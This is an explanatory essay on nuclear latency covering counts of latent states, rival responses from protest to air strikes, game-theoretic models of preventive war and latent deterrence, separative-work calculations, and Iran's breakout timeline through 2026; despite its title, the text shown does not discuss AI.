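# When Rivals Treat a Civilian Nuclear Program as a Threat, and What This Suggests About National AI Buildouts

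## What nuclear latency is and what counts as alarm

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to make nuclear weapons without having made them. Researchers usually count a country as latent from the year it first runs a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium, because a bomb needs one of those materials and the same plants also make fuel for power stations. Some thirty countries have run such plants since the 1940s, and ten of them built the bomb. Many of the others faced little more than complaints from abroad, while a few faced sanctions, sabotage or air attack.

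The worry that states might turn civilian nuclear power to military use is nearly as old as the technology. A workshop report from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, traces it to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

### One set of plants, two products

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and most power reactors need fuel that contains 3 to 5 percent. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. In the common design, operators feed a uranium gas into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, and gas very slightly richer in uranium-235 passes on to the next machine, through hundreds or thousands of machines in turn. If operators keep feeding the product back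 in, the same machines can enrich it to about 90 percent. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives that level as weapons-grade. Producing reactor fuel takes well over half the work needed to reach it.

Plutonium is made inside a running reactor, when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant later dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The civilian reason to do this is to get more energy from the fuel, since today's reactors use only about 5 percent of its energy potential, according to a paper on nuclear recycling by Pochon. Reprocessing lets operators burn some of what remains, though only a few countries have adopted it.

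There are good reasons to own either kind of plant. Enriching uranium at home also protects a country against a cut in supply. RSIS notes that Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American law will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. But the equipment is the same whatever the motive. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress, says that facilities that produce fuel for civilian reactors can also produce material for nuclear weapons.

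A usable weapon requires fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium), weaponization and a means of delivery. Weaponization means converting the material to metal, designing the bomb, making its parts and usually testing it. In the 1977 study *Swords from Plowshares*, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues judged that a state that already had the material could do this within a year. Delivery can mean a bomb carried by an aircraft or, harder, a warhead small and tough enough to ride a missile. Estimates of how long Japan would need vary a good deal depending on which kind of delivery is assumed. Outside observers often say six months to a year, but Scott Sagan's 2010 chapter *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* cites an internal Japanese government study that reportedly estimated three to five years. That estimate was for a miniaturized missile warhead and assumed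 larger plants to supply the plutonium.

Researchers date latency from the fissile material stage because programs tend to stall there. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls fissile material "the most essential ingredient for making a bomb". A 2005 survey by an American national laboratory, which Sagan reproduces, found that 18 countries had taken an interest in centrifuge enrichment but only seven had achieved successful production, after an average of 14 years. For reprocessing, 19 countries had taken an interest and 13 had succeeded, after an average of ten years. Sagan considers these averages poor forecasts because they combine advanced industrial states with poor ones, and early starters with states that had to work around export controls. They are still reasonable evidence that the step is hard.

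No arms control treaty deals with nuclear latency directly, as the Wilson Center report observes. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and promised to help other members with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The other members renounced the bomb but kept an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. They also agreed to safeguards, which are checks by the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can lawfully master the hardest part of a bomb program under inspection and then leave the treaty on ninety days' notice.

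### Counting the latent states

The standard count, from Fuhrmann and Tkach's *Almost nuclear* (2015), is that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, and only 10 of them went on to acquire arsenals. Fuhrmann (2016) published the underlying data as *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, which lists 253 plants with their dates of operation. Where possible, it also records each plant's size, whether the state built it in secret, whether it had a military purpose, whether it had foreign help and whether it was under IAEA safeguards. The three size grades are laboratory plants, which test a process; pilot plants, which are forerunners of industrial ones; and commercial plants, which run at industrial scale.

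Other tallies differ by a country or two. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 latent states. Five of these (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a weapons program, 17 had one at some time but never built a bomb, and ten acquired nuclear weapons, which South Africa later gave up. Since 27 of the 32 pursued weapons at some time, a government has some reason to be suspicious of a foreign enrichment plant. But if it had predicted a bomb every time, it would have been wrong in 22 of the 32 cases.

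Not all of these states were close to a weapon. According to Lodgaard's review of a later book by Fuhrmann, the book separates thirteen countries that got only as far as making gram quantities of fissile material, ten that could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten that acquired nuclear weapons. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019), an undergraduate thesis that sets out the Fuhrmann and Tkach data by country, shows ten states that never ran anything larger than a laboratory plant, including Algeria, Egypt and Sweden.

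Looser measures give far more alarming totals, and Sagan wrote his chapter largely to criticize them. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, provided they had the required fissile material. Within a year Greenpeace was omitting that condition and citing him for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months".

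Scholars made a related mistake when they tried to measure nuclear latency. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study scored countries on ten indicators of industrial and scientific capacity. He could not directly observe whether a country had competent explosives and electronics specialists, so he checked whether it manufactured cars, or assembled them and made radios and television sets. His proxy for nuclear engineers was three years of running a research reactor. By this test, 34 states had a latent capability in 1982. Richard Stoll extended the data to 1992 and counted 48, assuming that any country could buy uranium on the world market. Neither man checked whether a country could enrich uranium or separate plutonium. North Korea failed Stoll's test for 1992, although it had already removed plutonium-bearing fuel from its Yongbyon reactor. In 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published a refined version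 that ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before the first North Korean nuclear test.

Sagan argues that such indices measure self-sufficiency, meaning whether a country could eventually build a bomb without outside help, which no country has ever done. He wants to know how quickly a country could build one, but he doubts that any single number can answer that and calls a general measure of latency "likely to be a chimera". Engineers have tried to measure it anyway. Technical work such as *Nuclear Weapons Latency* defines latency as the time a state would need to build a weapon. By that definition a new enrichment plant *reduces* South Korea's latency, whereas a political scientist would say the plant increases it.

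Counting plants, as Fuhrmann and Tkach did, answers the complaint about car factories and television sets, but the starting dates still don't show how quickly a country could build a bomb. In 1977, Wohlstetter's group estimated that Japan and West Germany were a year from a bomb, Brazil and Iran four years, and North Korea, grouped with states that had little or no nuclear infrastructure, six years or more. Yet according to McKinney's table, the dataset counts Iran as latent from 1974 and North Korea from 1975. Both had laboratory-scale work, and at that scale it is often hard to tell a small plant from ordinary research. It seems better to treat latency as a continuum, as a Carnegie Endowment (2017) study does, and the first year as the point where a country enters it.

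### From protest to attack

Alarm here means a government's stated fear of another state's nuclear program and any action it takes against that program. The actions can be roughly ranked by seriousness. The mildest is a protest, in private or in public. A government may also withhold technology, fuel or consent, which is more serious. American presidents of both parties have done this with South Korea's requests to enrich and reprocess on a commercial scale. A stronger response is to impose economic sanctions or refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can make sanctions binding on all states. Sabotage, including cyberattacks on plants, is more serious still. The two most serious actions are planning or threatening a strike and carrying one out, as happened to nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria. Governments skip steps and sometimes take several at once, so they don't always follow this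 order.

The rungs of the ladder are different kinds of response. States have feared a program without wanting to stop it, and have wanted to stop one without deciding to use force. American officials once feared a West German bomb. State Department intelligence reports that Burr edited for publication show that analysts at an early stage thought West Germany, and even Sweden, likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Those fears proved unfounded, and most of the public learned of them only when the papers were declassified, so a lack of public alarm does not show that officials were calm.

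A government may want to stop another country's nuclear program without seeing that country as an enemy. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* examines American efforts in the 1970s to prevent fuel-making in Iran, South Korea and Pakistan and to block West Germany's nuclear sale to Brazil. Washington was on working terms with all of these governments and allied with several. It wanted fewer enrichment and reprocessing plants, whoever owned them. Cleary judges the results mixed, partly because Washington kept putting other interests first, which a government that feared attack would be unlikely to do.

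The threshold for using force is higher still. A government may fear a rival's program and want it gone, but decide that a strike would fail or start a war too damaging to risk. Counting only attacks would therefore miss much of the fear, while counting sanctions would include much policy that has little to do with fear.

### Five programs

Five countries come up again and again in arguments about what frightens rivals. The years here are those in McKinney's table.

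West Germany became latent in 1964 and reached pilot scale in 1967. According to a declassified US estimate released by the CIA, only "very fundamental changes", such as the breakup of the major alliances, would lead West Germany to use its capability.

Japan became latent in 1968, lost that status in 1970, and has run enrichment or reprocessing plants since 1975. Whitlark and Mehta call it arguably the most advanced latent state. Over the same period, it has received substantial American military and economic assistance.

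Dunlap recounts that Brazil rejected the NPT in 1968. In 1975 it signed a nuclear deal with West Germany that Gall (1976) called "momentous," and in 1979 it became latent. The United States worked against the deal, but no government is known to have come close to attacking Brazilian plants.

Iran counts as latent from 1974, when the Shah ruled and was an American ally, though it reached pilot scale only in 2002. Since its concealed work was exposed in 2003, it has faced almost every rung of the ladder, up to the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which Verma (2026) describes in *Emerging Nuclear Dynamics in West Asia and Northeast Asia*.

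North Korea became latent in 1975 and reached pilot scale in 1983. It faced sanctions and threats, but no attack on its plants, before it tested a bomb in 2006.

Rivals respond to more than a country's nuclear plants. Wohlstetter estimated that West Germany and Japan were three years closer to a bomb than Iran or Brazil, yet of the four, foreign aircraft bombed only Iran. The pattern has lasted. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) writes that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan could all build a bomb quickly and that everyone understands this, yet few if any foreign observers believe they are trying to.

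RSIS recommends that the IAEA weigh a country's intent alongside its stockpiles. But Whitlark and Mehta point out that outsiders can hardly ever be certain of a state's intentions, which may change after the plants are running. Sagan adds that leaders may be undecided, leaving foreign intelligence services no settled intention to find. Rivals therefore have to rely on outward signs, such as secrecy, speeches, alliances and inspections, and on what they already believe about the country.

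## Why a weapon that does not yet exist can provoke or deter

A government that bombs a rival's enrichment plant loses money and lives immediately, and may face retaliation, to remove a danger that may never come. It could bargain instead. Because war destroys things both sides value, there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible leaders fail to find one. One of his answers explains why a state might go to war now over strength its rival does not yet have.

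### A promise that nobody can enforce

In Fearon's model, two states divide a stake, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in every period. One state is rising, so its chance of winning a war increases from p₁ now to p₂ from the next period on. In each period the rising state demands a share of the stake, and the declining state either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole stake for good. Both states value a share received next period at d times the same share received now, where d is slightly less than 1.

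Some illustrative numbers (not Fearon's) show the trap. Suppose the rising state's chance of victory goes from 0.5 to 0.6, d is 0.9, and the declining state loses 1 by fighting a war, as much as the whole stake is worth in one period. Over all periods the stake is worth 10. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 4, which is half the stake minus the loss from fighting. A permanent even split would give each side 5, and both would prefer it to war.

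But the even split will not last, because from the next period the rising state can demand 0.7 of the stake. The declining state would then rather accept 0.3 than fight from a weaker position. Those later shares are worth only 2.7 to it today. Even if the rising state gives up the whole stake in the current period, the declining state's total is 3.7, less than the 4 it expects from attacking now, so it attacks. In general, the declining state does better by attacking when d × p₂ − p₁ is greater than C × (1 − d)², where C is its cost of war.

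Fearon calls this a commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, because no higher authority would enforce the promise. The problem arises even when neither side has misread the other. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an eventual attack. In the nuclear case, a state can feel threatened by a neighbour's program because it expects to give way more often in later disputes, even if it does not expect to be bombed.

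Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would be able to press harder in the Balkans and that Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, would have to accept it. Russia might have liked to head off an attack by promising restraint, but such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon thinks the preventive motive made Berlin more willing to gamble but did not cause the war by itself.

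He also saw a way out, which is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let the others take compensation. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, doubt that this would work for a weapon as consequential as the bomb. After each concession the same shift in power would still lie ahead, so the threatened state would ask for another, until the concessions endangered the state making them. Their model also rules out arms control because it assumes that neither side can monitor the other well enough to catch cheating. They defend that assumption for the Soviet Union in the 1940s and Israel in the 1960s, but it is harder to defend for a plant that IAEA inspectors visit.

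### What the rival does not know

In Fearon's model, everyone can see the shift coming. In practice, most programs that could lead to a bomb never do. Bas and Coe therefore give the new weapon some probability of arriving in each period. War becomes more likely when the potential shift is large, probable and lasting. Because governments act on the shift they expect, they may attack a program that would never have produced a weapon, or leave alone one that is about to succeed.

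President Truman wrote himself a note in June 1946 about getting "plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand" and dropping one on Stalin. He did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States held back partly because it expected the Soviets to need much longer to build one. Other accounts emphasize American unreadiness for war or moral qualms. Bas and Coe also disagree with Fearon about what the threatened state fears. In their account, when either side may get the new weapon, a later war is a real possibility, and expecting one makes an early war more likely.

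Truman knew that the Soviets were trying to build a bomb, but a rival may not know even that much about the state it fears. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this uncertainty. One state decides whether to invest in arming, and its rival receives a signal that may fail to reveal arming. Arming can make sense only if the gain from it, discounted because it comes later, exceeds the cost of the investment. A preventive war can make sense only if that discounted gain also exceeds the value the war would destroy. When both conditions hold, the outcome depends on how likely the rival is to detect arming. If detection is almost certain, the state does not arm, because its chance of succeeding undetected is too small to justify the expense, and the rival has no reason to attack. If the rival could easily miss the effort, the state is tempted to arm in secret. The rival knows this and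 may attack on weak evidence, sometimes hitting a state that had decided against the bomb.

So a state with an innocent program has a strong interest in openness. Yet *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) finds that better monitoring does not always help. In this later model, one state invests in a nuclear program while the other watches it imperfectly and waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent. The program advances, and the observer finds out, at random times. The model can produce surprise bombs, crises over suspected progress and wars fought by mistake. Bas and Coe also prove that no war occurs in the model once the weapon exists, so the observer has only a limited time to attack.

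They report that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, account for most of the history between states seeking the bomb and their potential attackers. They also find that slowing a program down or watching it more closely may encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that a well-informed rival can safely wait before attacking, and a state that expects its rival to wait has less to fear from starting a program.

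Bargaining can create a similar incentive. Bas and Coe argue that a nonproliferation deal is possible only where costly conflict would otherwise follow. It is most likely when the program is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous and is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, while an early one is backed only by the threat of sanctions. A government that expects a better offer later will therefore refuse the early one and keep building.

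### A rule of thumb for strikes

A short formula can hold most of this together. It is a simplification made for this reference and appears in none of the works above. A strike tempts a rival when

q × s × Δ > c

Here q is the rival's estimate of the chance that the program will end in a bomb if nobody attacks it, and s is the chance that a strike would stop the program. Δ is the loss the rival expects if the program produces a bomb, and c is the harm the rival would suffer from striking, including retaliation and diplomatic damage. Both Δ and c are fractions of everything at stake between the two states.

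Suppose the rival would lose 0.3 if the bomb were built and 0.05 by striking, and a strike has an even chance of working (s = 0.5). If the rival puts the chance of a bomb at q = 0.2, a strike would avert an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is less than 0.05, so restraint is the better choice. At q = 0.6, the averted loss is 0.09 and striking is better. The threshold is q = 1/3. A change in the rival's belief about where the plants lead is enough to change its choice, even if the plants stay the same. Digging the plants deeper can make restraint the better choice again. At q = 0.6, cutting s to 0.25 lowers the averted loss to 0.045.

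The candidate causes of alarm should move these terms in different ways:

- **Enmity** should mainly raise Δ, since a bomb is worse in hostile hands. It may also raise q, because an enemy's ambiguous plant is easier to take for a weapons plant.
- **Secrecy** should raise q, as a state with only civilian aims has less to hide. But nobody can bomb a plant they have not found, so secrecy also lowers s.
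- **Leaders' words** should raise q when they speak of wanting the bomb, and Δ when they threaten to destroy a neighbour.
- **Alliances** should raise c if a strong protector might hit back, and lower q if the protector's promise makes a national bomb unnecessary.
- **Inspections** should lower q while they turn up nothing amiss. They also show outsiders where the plants are, which could raise s.

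Technical progress pulls in two directions, because a more advanced program is closer to a bomb and usually harder to destroy.

The formula treats the decision to strike as now or never, although the observer in Bas and Coe's later model gains by waiting to learn more. It also counts a strike as either a success or a failure, when a strike may only delay the program by a few years. Its most serious omission is that an attack can change the target's mind about building a bomb. The case for latency as a *deterrent* rests on that possibility.

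### How an unbuilt bomb might protect its owner

In March 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general, warned that his country would arm with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it did so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant but no bomb. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann treats this kind of threat as a common strategy and distinguishes three ways it might work.

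Under what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build the bomb if others challenge it. Egypt's president Nasser said in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. The threat is fairly credible, but the punishment is mild, since the challenger only has to live with another nuclear state. Deterrence by delayed attack is harsher, because the state would assemble a bomb during a war and use it. Fuhrmann thinks China and North Korea would be prudent to keep this in mind when dealing with Japan. Deterrence by doubt depends on the fear that a bomb may already exist. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have one. Iraq had begun a crash program the previous August, hoping for a weapon by April, but the war ended first.

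Iraq's defeat illustrates the first obstacle on Fuhrmann's list, that the punishment comes late. An attacker may not think that far ahead, may care less about distant harm, or may win before the bomb is ready. A state that breaks out also risks sanctions and lost friendships, and it can carry out the threat only once. Finally, a latent program may provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent, or set off an arms race.

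Fuhrmann expects latency to overcome these obstacles and deter rivals when three conditions hold. The state has an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about, it faces a grave threat, and it shows restraint by keeping its treaty commitments and avoiding work that is useful only for weapons. A working plant shortens the time needed to build a bomb and makes other governments more aware that the state could build one. In the early 1980s Belgium could have built a bomb about as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina, which had an active program, worried other states. The threat must be grave because nobody believes a country would go nuclear over a minor incident, such as the brief Russian intrusion into Japanese airspace in 2006. A state that is racing for the bomb may still deter by doubt or delayed attack, but Fuhrmann expects it to run a greater risk of a preventive strike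 and to gain nothing from threatening to proliferate. Even under good conditions, he expects the benefits of latency to be small and unreliable.

A threat to build the bomb if attacked deters a rival only if the rival believes the state might otherwise not build it. Suppose, keeping the numbers used for the strike condition, that any failed strike makes the target certain to build the bomb. If the rival puts the chance of a bomb without a strike, q, at 0.6, its expected loss from leaving the program alone is 0.18. Striking brings an immediate loss of 0.05 plus an even chance of losing 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.20. The strike that looked worthwhile before is now the worse option. But if the rival is already sure that the bomb is coming, its expected loss is 0.30 from leaving the program alone and still 0.20 from striking, so striking is the better option.

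The main dispute is whether a state can create that belief. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought that having only the capacity to build bombs would invite instability. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, objected that weaponless deterrence assumes more foresight than anyone should count on. Tristan Volpe, a political scientist, doubts that a state can still reassure its rivals once it is able to produce and weaponize fissile material. Fuhrmann replies that it can, for instance by ratifying the NPT and complying with it. Fearon's argument suggests a limit to such reassurance. A government's good behaviour may be sincere, but it cannot bind a later government that is a few months from a bomb and has a new quarrel.

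The other disagreement is about what happens as a state gets closer to a bomb. In Bas and Coe's later model, an apparently imminent bomb triggers the attack, while Fuhrmann expects a state closer to the bomb to have more influence, provided that it stays restrained. He adds that mature programs are hard to destroy, because operators can scatter, bury and rebuild the plants, and because bombing a working site may spread radioactive material. One of his examples is Iran, which has at least five known sites and an enrichment plant some 300 feet under a mountain. The United States and Israel have since attacked Iran's nuclear sites anyway, so this protection does not always deter an attack.

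## Enrichment, reprocessing and breakout time

A government estimating q, the chance that a rival's program will end in a bomb, usually starts with the rival's plants, because it can count machines and material, or let inspectors count them, far more easily than it can learn the rival's plans. Analysts often use these counts to estimate breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, starting from its known stocks and plants. Much of the diplomacy over Iran has focused on breakout time, although it covers only part of what a rival wants to know.

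### What rivals look for

The most obvious warning sign is the enrichment level. The IAEA classes uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 as low enriched. Uranium at or above 20 percent is highly enriched and considered "direct use" material, which a state could put into a weapon without enriching it further. The line is partly a convention. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues) notes that uranium above 10 percent could in theory make a practical weapon. But power reactors run on about 5 percent and research reactors can use 20 percent, so a country that goes much higher needs to explain why. In late 2024 the IAEA remarked that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing highly enriched uranium (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, 2024).

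A plant's enrichment capacity depends on the type of its centrifuges as well as their number. Analysts rate centrifuges in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of enrichment. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts Iran's oldest machines at about 0.8 to 1 SWU a year, its newest at 6 to 10, and a modern commercial machine in Europe or the United States at about 50. Better machines also make a plant smaller and easier to hide, a risk that Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* stresses.

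Plutonium needs no enrichment, so rivals watch for reactors suited to making it and, above all, for reprocessing plants, which can separate it from used fuel. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

Rivals also notice where a state puts its plants. Iran's Fordow enrichment plant is under a mountain. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which diplomats believe is in a tunnel network, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Burial lowers s in the strike condition, but it may also raise q, since a plant that makes civilian fuel has no commercial reason to be under a mountain. However, a state that expects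 an air attack has reason to bury a peaceful plant too, which weakens that inference.

### How much work enrichment takes

An enrichment plant splits a feed of uranium into a product, which is richer in uranium-235, and a leftover stream called tails, which is poorer. Let F, P and W be the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and let f, p and w be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W, and the uranium-235 must balance as well, which gives

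F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The separative work S is then

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is called the value function. It is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a mixture approaches purity in either one. S is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered it. *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), an MIT class note, explains that engineers use S because it is proportional to the amount of gas that must flow through an ideal plant, and therefore to the equipment and energy required.

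Take one kilogram of 90 percent uranium made from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with tails of 0.3 percent. The feed is 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218.25 kilograms, which leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. Multiplying each by its mass gives

S = 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU

The same formula shows how much of that work a country has already done if it starts from enriched material. The table uses 0.3 percent tails.

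| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | SWU still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 | 193 | none |
| 5% (power reactor fuel) | 19 | 56 | 71% |
| 20% (research reactor fuel) | 4.6 | 18 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 98% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to high levels is done by the time it reaches 5 percent, a typical level for ordinary reactor fuel. The percentages are misleading because they make the steps look evenly spaced. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of uranium-238 for every kilogram of uranium-235. Enriching it to 5 percent removes about 120 of those kilograms, leaving 19. At 20 percent four remain, and at 60 percent two thirds of a kilogram.

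To estimate how many bombs a given amount of enrichment work could produce, most analysts use the IAEA's "significant quantity" as the amount of material per bomb. This is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

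Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects that people often mistake the figure for the least material a bomb could need. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's. The IAEA uses its figure to decide how often to inspect, and Moore estimates that adopting the American one would require inspections about twice as often. Because the agency is short of money, a change would be as much a political dispute among its members as a technical correction.

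By the IAEA's standard, one bomb takes about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which requires some 5,400 SWU to produce from natural uranium. Holdren puts the enrichment needed for a large power reactor's yearly fuel at 146,000 SWU, enough for some 15 bombs of the simplest "gun" type or 30 of the implosion type, in which explosives squeeze a smaller core.

Because of this gap, rivals compare a country's fuel plants with its reactors. Holdren estimates that before June 2025 Iran could do 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its single power reactor at Bushehr, which Russia fuels anyway, but even 60,000 SWU would have been enough for about six gun-type bombs or twelve implosion bombs a year. He thinks Iran most likely wanted a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cutoff, and a start on fueling later reactors, all at once. Plant size doesn't show which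 motive matters most, because every new enrichment industry is too small at first. How a country uses its enriched uranium is better evidence. Albright and colleagues observe that Iran did not prioritize building up its stock of reactor-grade uranium and instead fed much of it back into the centrifuges to make 20 and 60 percent enriched uranium, far beyond its civilian needs.

### Iran's year and Iran's week

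In the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its program in exchange for sanctions relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, together with the European Union's foreign policy chief. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) contains the deal's text. For ten years Iran could install no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment at Natanz, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. For 15 years it could enrich only to 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level, and keep no nuclear material at Fordow.

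The deal also covered plutonium. Iran agreed to rebuild its research reactor at Arak so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, to send the used fuel abroad for the reactor's lifetime, and to do no reprocessing for 15 years. Inspectors would monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the production of key centrifuge parts for 20.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the enrichment limits meant that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb at its declared plants. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, which takes about 940 SWU to enrich to 3.67 percent. A bomb needs 5,400 SWU in total, which leaves about 4,400. At 0.8 to 1 SWU each per year, 5,060 IR-1 machines do between 4,050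 and 5,060 SWU a year, so they would need between ten and a half and 13 months. Relaxing either the stockpile limit or the centrifuge limit would have shortened that time.

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Friess and colleagues give its stock of highly enriched uranium as 123.5 kilograms in February 2024 and 274.8 kilograms a year later. Just before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms at up to 60 percent. From February 2025 until the attacks, the stock grew by about 40 kilograms a month, roughly five times the rate that Albright and colleagues had calculated for the autumn of 2024.

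Published breakout estimates fell well before the stockpile peaked. A State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran might need as little as one week to break out. Albright and colleagues also estimated a week or less in November 2024, using only part of the 60 percent stock and four groups of advanced centrifuges. In May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week". These times were short mainly because Iran already had a stockpile of enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues calculated that the Fordow plant would need about a month and a half to make one bomb's worth of material from uranium enriched below 5 percent, and about five and a half months from natural uranium.

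Breakout time also depended on experience. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran had gone back to the deal's limits, its breakout time would have stayed under a year because it had learned to run better centrifuges. Shipping out a country's uranium and dismantling its machines does not remove what its engineers have learned.

Analysts disagree about how many bombs the same stockpile could produce. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates nine from the 440.9 kilograms. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said as many as ten (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026), and Holdren arrives at 11 to 14. Different technical assumptions are enough to explain the spread. Goldston's figures fit a calculation that leaves the tails, the uranium left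 over from enrichment, at 20 percent, which saves enrichment work but wastes uranium-235. Holdren assumes tails of 0.3 percent and a smaller core.

Goldston also estimates that enriching this uranium to its current level took about 55,330 SWU, and that bringing all of it to 90 percent would take only 564 more. Bombing a centrifuge hall destroys the capacity for further enrichment, but the enriched uranium remains usable unless the attacker destroys or removes it too. Holdren calculates that with a quarter of the stock and about 1 percent of its former centrifuges, Iran could make enough uranium enriched to 93 percent for three bombs in four and a half months.

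It is uncertain whether Iran can still reach the material. Its foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble. In November, inspectors still could not verify the location of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

### What breakout time leaves out

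Breakout time covers only the production of weapons-grade material, after which a state still has to build a bomb. When the 2015 deal was concluded, American intelligence judged that Iran would need about a year to build one. It assumed that Iran could do this work while enriching uranium, so the whole process would also take about a year. In April 2022 a State Department official again estimated about a year for weaponization. By then breakout time had fallen from a year to a week, but the time needed to produce a weapon had barely changed.

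General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to build a weapon. Holdren considers any estimate from a month to a year respectable. In May 2026, American intelligence still put Iran nine to 12 months from a weapon, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. IAEA reports have indicated that Iran lacks a viable weapon design and a suitable detonation system. The agency's conversion times, such as one to three weeks to turn pure uranium or plutonium compounds into metal bomb parts, are much shorter because they assume that everything else is already built and tested.

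A rival still has good reason to care about the first stage. Albright and colleagues warned that inspectors might not promptly detect a one-week breakout if Iran delayed their access. Once the material has left a known plant, the rival may not find it again, and the slower work of building the bomb could go on elsewhere. The one-week estimate is therefore a poor guide to when a bomb would exist, but it does indicate how much time outsiders would have to act while they still knew where the material was.

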